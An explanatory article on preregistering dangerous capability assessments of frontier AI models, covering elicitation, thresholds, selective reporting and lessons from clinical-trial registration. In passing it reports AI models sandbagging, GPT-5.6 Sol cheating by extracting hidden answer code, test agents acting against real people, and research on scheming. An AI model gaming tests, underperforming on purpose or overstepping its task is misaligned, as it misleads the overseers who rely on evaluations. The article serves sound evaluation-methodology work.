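# Preregistering dangerous capability assessments of frontier AI models

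## Capability assessments, preregistration and registered reports

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. The models assessed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the AI developers who belong to that industry body. It reports that the tests typically check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research autonomously. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people or undermine human control.

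Preregistration means recording a study's questions, methods and analysis in a time-stamped document before anyone knows the results. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, social scientists followed later, and some researchers now want preregistration for experiments on AI. An evaluator who preregistered a dangerous capability assessment would write down the tasks, the effort to draw out the model's abilities, the thresholds and the analysis before testing began. The details the document needs depend on how the tests work and which choices the evaluator can make.

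### Who runs the tests, and what they consist of

Developers test their own models before release, and governments and independent research organisations also test them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release, and in July 2026 it published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* jointly with its US counterpart. These tests do not certify that a model is safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI judged the science too young for an outside evaluator to declare a system safe.

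The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions on a subject such as virology. The model answers them, and a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme that specialists wrote. AISI can finish these automated tests within a few days, but it warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone, because answering set questions does not resemble how people use a model.

In an agent task, the model must work through many steps by itself to reach a goal. It has a set of tools and a software "scaffold" that feeds results back to it and handles errors. A common agent task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, where the model has to find text hidden in a target computer. Larger versions use a cyber range, a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses. AISI has noted that its ranges lacked features of well-defended real networks, such as human defenders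 who respond to an intrusion.

In expert red teaming, specialists test the model for hours or days. They may follow a fixed scenario, or start from a broad goal and see how far the model gets. This gives a close view of what the model can do, though the experts usually try each scenario only once. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, for instance whether novices with access to it complete more steps of a laboratory procedure. Such trials can take weeks, so AISI plans to run the quick automated tests first and move to the slower kinds if the results are worrying. That plan depends on the quick tests missing little, and AISI lists whether they do as an open question.

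### From a score to a release decision

Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out when they will test their models and what they will do about the results. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said that safeguards or other action are required. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual reasoning. A developer imagines how a future system could cause harm, identifies abilities that would appear before the dangerous one, designs proxy tasks for those abilities, and holds back development or deployment if a model succeeds at them. This works only if the early sign appears long enough before the full capability for someone to notice and stop.

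The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes assessments by the argument they support. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that the developer already considers safe, the developer may infer that the new one is safe too. If that comparison doesn't establish safety, the evaluator tests whether the model removes a particular bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, the evaluator has to simulate a large part of the attack.

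OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two alternative conditions for its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model meets the threshold if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many important, hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for an upcoming model. It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold. In response, the company introduced stricter isolation and encryption of the model's files, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, and planned to open advanced cybersecurity work to a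 group of testers first.

The wording of a threshold leaves open much of how to test for it and what score would meet it. "Many hardened systems" does not specify how many systems, how hardened, or how many attempts the model gets. Someone also has to decide which tests count. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a later model, lists the evaluations that inform the Critical cybersecurity judgement separately from "additional informational assessments".

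### Why a low score is hard to read

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Elicitation effort is the staff time, computing, attempts and methods used to do this. AISI rewrites prompts, adjusts settings such as the randomness of the model's output, trains the model further on relevant material, gets around its safeguards and builds better scaffolds. Even so, it wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit the best performance a well-motivated attacker could.

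A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure has several possible explanations. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. The model may also have refused or sandbagged, which means performing below its ability on a test, whether by its own strategy or because someone trained it to. In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI added that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts, and described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

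Elicitation can also inflate a score. An engineer who tunes prompts on the same tasks used for scoring has partly fitted the prompts to those tasks. The standard remedy is to score the model on held-out tasks, which are kept separate from those used to develop prompts and tools.

### An invented assessment

Suppose a developer is about to release a model called Heron. Under the developer's published threshold, only vetted customers will get Heron's advanced cybersecurity functions if the model can take control of a defended company network without human help. The developer hires an outside evaluator, who has three weeks to assess Heron. The evaluator makes the choices below, each of which has at least one reasonable alternative.

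| Choice | What the evaluator settles on | A reasonable alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A near-final version, safeguards off | The release version, available four days before launch |
| Tasks | Six simulated networks: two for practice, four held out | All six for both purposes |
| Tools | Standard hacking software, no internet | Internet access, as a real attacker would have |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers for eight days, working on prompts and scaffold | Further training on hacking tasks |
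| Attempts and budget | Ten attempts per held-out network, 20 million tokens each | Fewer attempts with a larger budget |
| Scoring | Success means retrieving a planted file | Partial credit for each stage of the attack |
| Lost runs | Replace attempts that a technical fault cuts short | Count them as failures |
| Decision rule | Threshold crossed if Heron succeeds at least twice in ten attempts on any held-out network | A minimum average across all four networks |

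(Tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes, and the usual unit for limiting how long it may work. A decision rule is the stated link between a test result and the conclusion or action that follows.)

Several of these choices have visibly affected real tests. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested about a month after the model's launch, solved a range in 3 of 10 attempts that no model had solved before. AISI's February 2026 estimate of how fast cyber ability was growing assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access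 to mirror an attacker's tools, but tightened its controls after some agents took sustained action against real people.

Now the evaluator tests Heron. It fails all ten attempts on three of the held-out networks and succeeds once on the fourth, which puts it below the threshold under the decision rule. But an engineer reading the logs notices that several of the failed attempts on the fourth network stopped at the token limit while Heron was still making progress. The evaluator runs ten more attempts on that network with 60 million tokens each, and four succeed.

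With the launch three days away, the evaluator leads its report with one success in forty attempts, concludes that Heron has not crossed the threshold, and mentions the longer runs in an appendix. The developer releases Heron to all its customers with its ordinary safeguards. Although every statement in the report is true, a regulator cannot tell from it whether 20 million tokens was the limit from the start, or whether the evaluator asked for two successes only after seeing one.

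### Preregistration, and what it permits

A registered copy of the table would settle both points. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines preregistration as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes. Researchers usually do this by posting the plan to an independent registry, which preserves it and lets others find it, sometimes after a delay. AISI has also used the word for an internal step in which it approves methods and draft reports before it gets access to a model.

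The plan separates confirmatory analyses, which researchers fix before they see the results, from exploratory analyses, which they choose afterwards. For Heron, the forty attempts at 20 million tokens are confirmatory and the ten longer ones are exploratory. The distinction matters largely for statistical reasons. Researchers often call a finding significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, but that figure holds only for a single planned test. Someone who runs twenty independent tests where no real effect exists has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a reader who sees only that result will greatly overestimate the evidence for an effect.

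Exploratory results can be the most important ones in a capability assessment. Heron's four break-ins are hardly a statistical accident, and they show that it can break into a network with 60 million tokens. The unplanned runs don't give a clean estimate of how often it would succeed on other networks, since the evaluator picked the fourth network because Heron had already done best there. Under preregistration, the evaluator could still consider these runs, and the developer could still act on them.

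Preregistration also allows changes of plan. *Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile*, by Nosek, Beck and colleagues, calls it "a plan, not a prison". The paper advises researchers to amend the plan before seeing data where they can, to report the planned analysis beside the changed one, and to list every deviation, meaning any departure from the registered plan, with its reason. The earlier paper by Nosek and colleagues gives the example of a psychologist who plans to test 100 infants but recruits only 60, some of whom fall asleep, which the plan did not cover. The psychologist can report all this, and readers can judge how much it matters. Evaluators have similar problems. In the Zero Energy test, Thesis9 reports, a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI disclosed the error, but a public plan lets readers check the intended set-up for themselves.

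A registration's effect depends on how detailed it is and whether anyone reads it. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, surveyed 300 preregistrations, which ranged from bare notes on a hypothesis to full protocols. In one sample of preregistered studies that Nosek and colleagues cite, 70% of the published papers left out at least one measured outcome. The registrations did not prevent these omissions, but they allowed other researchers to count them.

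### Registered reports, checklists and safety commitments

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) points out that some writers use "preregistration" for plans that reviewers have approved and others for plans that nobody has reviewed. When a plan passes peer review and a journal accepts the paper before the results exist, the paper is called a registered report. As *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes, reviewers examine the question, methods and analysis plan, and may ask for changes. The journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the outcome, provided the researchers keep to the protocol and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. After the study, reviewers check those two conditions and may not reopen the argument about methods.

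Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in psychology in which 56% of registered reports failed to confirm their first hypothesis, against 4% of ordinary articles. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for riskier ideas. For Heron, the advantage of a registered report would be that review happens before testing. A plain preregistration records a token limit whether or not it is adequate, but a reviewer could have objected to 20 million tokens while the evaluator still had time to raise the limit.

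A reporting checklist asks researchers to state details such as the number of runs and their settings, usually when they write up. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that machine learning has come to rely on such checklists to curb selective disclosure. They help readers repeat an experiment, but Heron's evaluator could fill one in completely and honestly without revealing when it chose the token limit or whether it had tried other scoring rules first.

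A conditional safety commitment is a developer's public promise to act if a model crosses a threshold. The frontier safety frameworks consist largely of such promises, which are easily mistaken for preregistration because both are written down in advance. The promise covers what the developer will do after the test, but it can leave the test itself almost entirely open. Heron's developer promised restrictions if the model crossed the threshold. The evaluator reported that the model had not crossed it, so the developer kept its word. Preregistration alone does not oblige the developer to act on the result, even if the evaluator registers and follows an exemplary plan. A decision rule connects the plan to the promise if the developer accepts the rule before testing starts. AISI has described a similar long-term aim, in which each capability threshold has a set of evaluations and a definition,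 fixed in advance, of which results lie above it.

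## How choices made after seeing results can hide a capability

Heron's evaluator could report a low score without falsifying anything, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it had chosen the details of the test before or after seeing the results. In real tests, those details can change a score substantially.

### The choices open to an evaluator

Psychologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. Vaccaro's paper on preregistering experiments with AI agents lists 31 of them in seven groups: the model, its scaffold and environment, the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Vaccaro compiled the list for behavioural experiments, in which language models play economic games or take tests of judgement, but a dangerous capability assessment involves nearly all the same choices.

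Vaccaro demonstrated the combined effect of such choices with a test for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The test had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, scores ranged from below zero to above 1. Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models, but a researcher could still pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

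An evaluator first has to choose which version of the model to test. A version that refuses questions about pathogens will do badly on a virology test even if it is capable of answering them correctly. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) surveyed developers' safety reports and found that few gave results from both before and after the developer added safeguards.

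The wording of the prompt matters less than it once did, at least on simple question sets. When the research group Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on a 198-question science test, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Tools and scaffolds have larger effects. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on a set of software repair tasks made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison of three scaffolds on a benchmark for AI assistants, in which the scaffold alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

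The number of attempts can matter even more. Google DeepMind originally allowed one attempt at its test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. The score rose to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. The higher score is more relevant if an attacker can retry unnoticed, and the lower one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

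When METR (2026), an independent evaluation organisation, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how cheating was scored. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. Technical problems can also remove data. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 software repair tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure difficulties. The missing 23 tasks are 4.6% of the set, enough to affect whether a score close to a threshold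 crosses it.

The evaluator also decides when to stop a run and what counts as success. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a cyber range in which stealing the target data takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. An evaluator watching the model's progress could stop a run well short of that limit and still accurately report what the model had achieved by then. The evaluator could also score a run that reaches the seventh milestone as a failure by counting only the final data theft, even though it would be a substantial success if milestones counted.

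A single fitted curve can produce several headline figures. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the time horizon at success rate *p* as *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), where *h* is the horizon at 50% and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% has a two-hour horizon at 80%. Both figures are correct, but the two-hour figure makes the model seem much safer.

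### Who gains from a low score

Safeguards against selective reporting arose mainly to catch exaggerated results, because drug companies want their trials to show an effect and developers competing on a benchmark want to come first. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may instead gain from a low score, since a high one can oblige it to delay a release, turn away customers or pay for stronger security. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges the general worry that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and disclose selectively.

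A low score is also easier to get than a high one, because a high score requires finding a set-up that works, while a team can keep a danger score low by no longer improving the prompts. AI Lab Watch reports that Meta's model scored 5% on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and that other researchers got 100% when they repeated the test with better elicitation. On some AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it, although Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable. AI Lab Watch chose these cases because they were bad, and they don't establish that either company wanted a low score, since haste or inexperience could have produced the same numbers.

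Developers also have reasons to report high scores. Hacking ability is a selling point for a model meant to find flaws in software, and a company that misses a danger may face consequences after release. OpenAI did announce that GPT-6 Astra met the company's own Critical threshold.

Outside evaluators can benefit from alarming findings, which attract press coverage and government attention. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI made this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. In both fields, they argued, researchers who expected a striking result relied on anecdotes and neglected more ordinary explanations. In one chess study, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, though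 the model may just have played badly.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required it to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and said the review had not changed its conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them.

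### The lowest of five runs

Suppose a model's true success rate is 24% and the threshold is 20%. Each run has 50 tasks, and the model succeeds or fails on each one independently. A score below 20% means nine successes or fewer, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

P(X ≤ 9) = Σ C(50, *k*) × 0.24^*k* × 0.76^(50−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 9, ≈ 0.207

An honest evaluator who does one run will wrongly place the model below the 20% threshold about a fifth of the time (probability 0.2066). An evaluator who does five independent runs and reports the lowest score will make the same error unless all five runs reach 20%, which gives a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.2066)⁵ ≈ 0.686. The lowest of the five scores averages about 17%.

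| What the evaluator does | Chance of reporting a score below 20% |
|---|---|
| Reports one run | 20.7% |
| Repeats the run once if the first score is 20% or more, and reports the second | 37.0% |
| Reports the lowest of five runs | 68.6% |
| Pools all five runs (250 tasks) | about 6% |

The same 250 results can thus support a misleading report most of the time or a correct one about 94% of the time, depending on how they are analyzed. If the rule also counts a score of exactly 20% as safe, the chance of a reassuring report rises to 31.8% for one run and 85.2% for the lowest of five runs.

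Pooling these runs makes sense because they differ only by luck. If each run had used a different prompt, some of the differences in score would be due to the prompts, and the best prompt would be a better guide than the pooled score to what an attacker could achieve. The evaluator would then need a fresh run with that prompt, because luck probably contributed to its first score.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

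Developers have chosen among private results on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, though in that case they wanted high scores. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on records of two million of these comparisons and found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels, while the public saw a score only for the variant they released. Meta tested 27 variants before it launched Llama 4.

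As in the lowest-of-five example, picking the most extreme result introduces a bias. If each variant's measured rating contains random error, the highest of several ratings will on average exceed the rating from a single submission. To test this on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different labels. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

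The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. It also gives conflicting figures for the simulated benefit, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. The researchers could establish that Meta had plenty of opportunity to select among its private variants, but they couldn't tell how much it gained because they couldn't see those variants' scores.

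Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It pointed out that the simulation used an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores, and that the two copies' margins of error overlapped. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. The overlap means the scores did not establish a real difference between the copies, but a developer who picks the higher score still benefits from a chance gap like this one.

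Arena also stressed that it published only the score of the model a developer released. The software developer Simon Willison thought this didn't address the problem, because the developer could still test dozens of variants and publish the one that scored highest.

LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* introduced a "provisional" label for scores where more than ten variants were tested privately in parallel. The label was to stay until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 still allows multiple private variants, but it marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers can't choose among votes that users cast later, so the new votes gradually remove the selection bias. A dangerous capability assessment has no such correction if the developer decides whether to release the model based on the first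 results.

### Choices made in good faith

Deliberate selection probably accounts for less of the problem than unintentional selection. Psychologists use the term p-hacking for trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant, and HARKing for presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to HARKing. It seems unlikely that most of them meant to deceive anyone.

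An evaluator can bias a result by checking some outcomes more carefully than others. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and a model succeeds on 12 of 50 tasks, or 24%. The evaluator expected fewer successes, so he reads their logs, finds that three exploited a loophole, and marks those three as failures. The score falls to 18%, below the threshold. Suppose another model succeeds on 9 of 50 tasks, also 18%, but its evaluator expected more. She reads the logs of the failures and drops five tasks that a technical fault had cut short. The score rises to 9 of 45, or 20%, which is no longer below the threshold.

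All of those corrections may be right, but the result is still biased because the evaluator chose which logs to read based on the score. The retest in the second row of the table has the same flaw. An evaluator may sincerely suspect a fault after a high score, but if they never suspect one after a low score, the chance of a reassuring report nearly doubles. A registered rule for checking logs and repeating runs would apply to both high and low scores.

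### A template for recording the choices

Vaccaro's template has researchers commit to these choices before they collect data. They name the exact model version, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. They fix the randomness settings and the limits on tokens, time and retries, and they record every prompt word for word. If a language model will grade the answers, they also register its version and instructions, and how they will treat refusals and malformed responses. For each confirmatory analysis, they state the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result.

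The template also asks how many prompts the researchers tried in pilot testing, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that produced the expected pattern. In a dangerous capability assessment, a very short history of pilot testing is also a concern, because the evaluator may have barely tried to elicit the capability.

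Under the template, researchers who plan to compare several models or prompts must list them all and report every result, so an evaluator who registered five runs could not quietly publish only one. The template also allows staged designs if researchers write down in advance how each pilot result will change the study. Bell and Kampman similarly suggest that machine learning researchers who can't predict the best settings can register their method of searching for them.

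Outsiders often can't rerun a dangerous capability assessment, because they have neither the secret tasks nor the version of the model without safeguards. This weakens an argument from some economists, who doubt that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, since anyone can run it again. Vaccaro also replies that cheap experiments make it easier to search for a preferred result, and that busy reviewers rarely test the alternatives.

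A dishonest researcher could still explore first and register only the set-up that worked. The template requires researchers to attest that data collection has not begun, but Vaccaro concedes that this does not guarantee compliance. A false attestation does leave a dated record, which others can compare with the raw outputs if the researcher has to share them.

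## What registration changed in clinical trials

People who want to preregister AI assessments often cite medicine, where journals and later US law made researchers register their trials. Registration has made selective reporting much easier to detect. How much it has improved the accuracy of published results is less clear, and many researchers have broken the rules.

### From hidden trials to public registers

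A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. For a long time it could choose which of them to publish in journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the journals. For 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, journals accurately reported only 11% of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive. The others were left unpublished or were published with a more favourable result emphasised. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over its suppression of results showing that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*).

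The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but many sponsors left trials out. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the editors of *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that they would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began recruiting on or after July 1, 2005. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) listed 20 fields that researchers had to complete, including the treatment, the target number of participants and the primary outcome, the main result the researchers designed the trial to measure.

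A 2007 US law added a requirement that sponsors of many trials post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Officials took another decade to settle exactly which trials the law covered, as DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre describe in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020). The final regulation took effect in 2017 and allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day.

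### Fewer positive results after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). It split the trials by publication date.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
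| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Paper clearly named a primary outcome | 23 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

Registration could plausibly cause such a fall. A heart trial measures many things, including deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and artery width, and researchers who have not named a primary outcome in advance can lead with whichever improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if researchers had been free to lead with those results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

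But the study cannot isolate the effect of registration, because all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were. Anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the results equally well. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to show a benefit. The NHLBI took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Journals also tightened their reporting standards. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They wrote that their design did not allow a causal conclusion.

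The dates in their tables weaken the link further. Thirteen of the 25 later trials came out before 2005, so the editors' rule cannot explain their results. Eighteen started before 2000, when the register did not yet exist, so their researchers cannot have registered before enrolling patients. Registering partway through could still have stopped them from switching outcomes if they had not yet seen the results.

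Studies that compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period find much smaller differences. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,122 trials published in December 2012. Of the unregistered trials, 60.9% reported a positive result, compared with 52.1% of the registered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and several design features, registered trials were about 13% less likely to be positive. The gap was almost the same whether researchers had registered before or after the trial began, so it is hard to attribute to committing to an outcome in advance.

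In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) compared trials that other researchers had already pooled because they tested similar treatments. Trials registered late or never tended to show larger benefits. Their odds ratios averaged 0.81 times those of trials registered in advance, where a lower ratio means a larger benefit. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so there may be no true difference. Researchers may also be more likely to register small or poorly run trials late, and the sample was too small to separate the effect of registration from the effects of trial size and quality.

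Both studies measured registration as researchers practised it. Odutayo and colleagues took each trial's primary outcome from the published paper, so a trial whose researchers had swapped in a positive outcome still counted as registered and positive. Registration may therefore have a larger effect when someone checks the paper against the register.

Some evidence also suggests that fewer negative trials go unreported. For four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013, Turner and colleagues found that journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. Journals exaggerated the newer drugs' average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. This is another before-and-after comparison, so changes other than registration may have contributed, and it includes only 30 trials of the newer drugs.

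### Checking papers against the register

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford (2019) tested whether five leading medical journals enforced the rules they had endorsed. They took all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and checked whether each paper reported the outcomes specified before the trial began, in a protocol or a register entry. If the researchers had changed an outcome and openly said so, the team counted it as correctly reported.

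Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had at least one discrepancy, counting mismatches in minor outcomes. In 13 trials (19%), researchers left out a primary outcome altogether. Across all the trials, they correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and they added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them. *The Lancet* printed 16 of its 20, after an average of 150 days, while *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 31 of theirs. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they used their own judgement to decide which outcomes to report. The team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, longer than most readers of a medical journal will ever take.

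### Late, vague and rewritten registrations

COMPare looked for outcome switching, which means reporting different outcomes from those registered. A researcher can avoid an obvious mismatch by registering late, registering something vague, or editing the entry.

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) found that 64% of 1,091 trials had been registered before they started. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) followed 176 trials submitted to that journal between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered 146 of them late, typically 193 days after the first participant enrolled. Other journals later published most of the 176, many despite claiming to follow the editors' rule, and only about a sixth of the published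 papers explicitly disclosed the problem. When *The BMJ* asked researchers who had registered late whether they had registered in advance, 72 answered and 60 of them incorrectly said yes, though some may have misunderstood the question.

A register entry can also misstate when the trial began. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* (2025) identifies two COVID-19 trials whose start dates changed in the register, which made late registrations look early. Blanco and colleagues guarded against this by taking the start date from the manuscript.

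Vague entries were already a problem in 2005, when De Angelis and colleagues complained that some drug companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name. Registered outcomes can also be vague. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (2026) requires up to six elements: the domain, the specific measurement, the metric, a cutoff if there is one, the type of variable and the time point. Suppose a researcher registers only the domain, "depression". With two rating scales, two ways of expressing the change and three measurement dates, the researcher can choose from 12 results that all match the entry. A full entry would be "the proportion of patients whose score on a named scale has fallen by at least half after eight weeks".

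Past versions of a trial's register entry can reveal changes that are missed by comparing only the latest version with the published paper. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, retrieved every past version of the entries for 1,746 trials at German university hospitals. They then compared a random sample of 292 with the published papers. In 161 of these (55%), the primary outcome had changed after the trial started. In 14% of the sample, the latest entry agreed with the paper, and only the older versions revealed a change. Only two of the 161 papers disclosed any change.

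Many of these changes were small, such as a clearer description of how a nurse or relative would record seizures. Deciding whether a registry entry matched a paper also took some judgement. But 23% of the sampled trials had a major change, in which researchers added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped it with a secondary one. They may have had good reasons, but the papers did not give them.

### Fines that nobody has paid

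DeVito and colleagues measured how often sponsors complied with the requirement to post results. By September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials and had posted them, on time or late, for 63.8%. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. According to DeVito and colleagues, the FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no sign that it had imposed any.

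The FDA has since done a little more to enforce reporting. Its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page on enforcement lists eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2021 and records no fines. The agency has also sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (2026). On March 30, 2026, it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of missing results and asked them to comply voluntarily. Its analysis found no reported results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers.

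The law has probably had some effect even without fines. DeVito and colleagues found that submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, especially among companies, and that experienced sponsors complied far more often than small ones. But a company that wants to withhold a bad result has had little to fear from the regulator.

### What carries over to AI testing

A public list of the studies that researchers have started may be the most useful feature of trial registration to copy. The FDA's files listed seven trials of the antidepressant vilazodone, but journals published only the two positive ones and none of the five negative ones. Turner and colleagues could establish this only because the regulator held the full list. If AI developers had to register each dangerous capability assessment before its first scored run, outsiders could see when a developer had started five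 assessments and published one. The list would need little more than a date, a model version and a subject for each assessment, so it could be public even where the tasks are secret.

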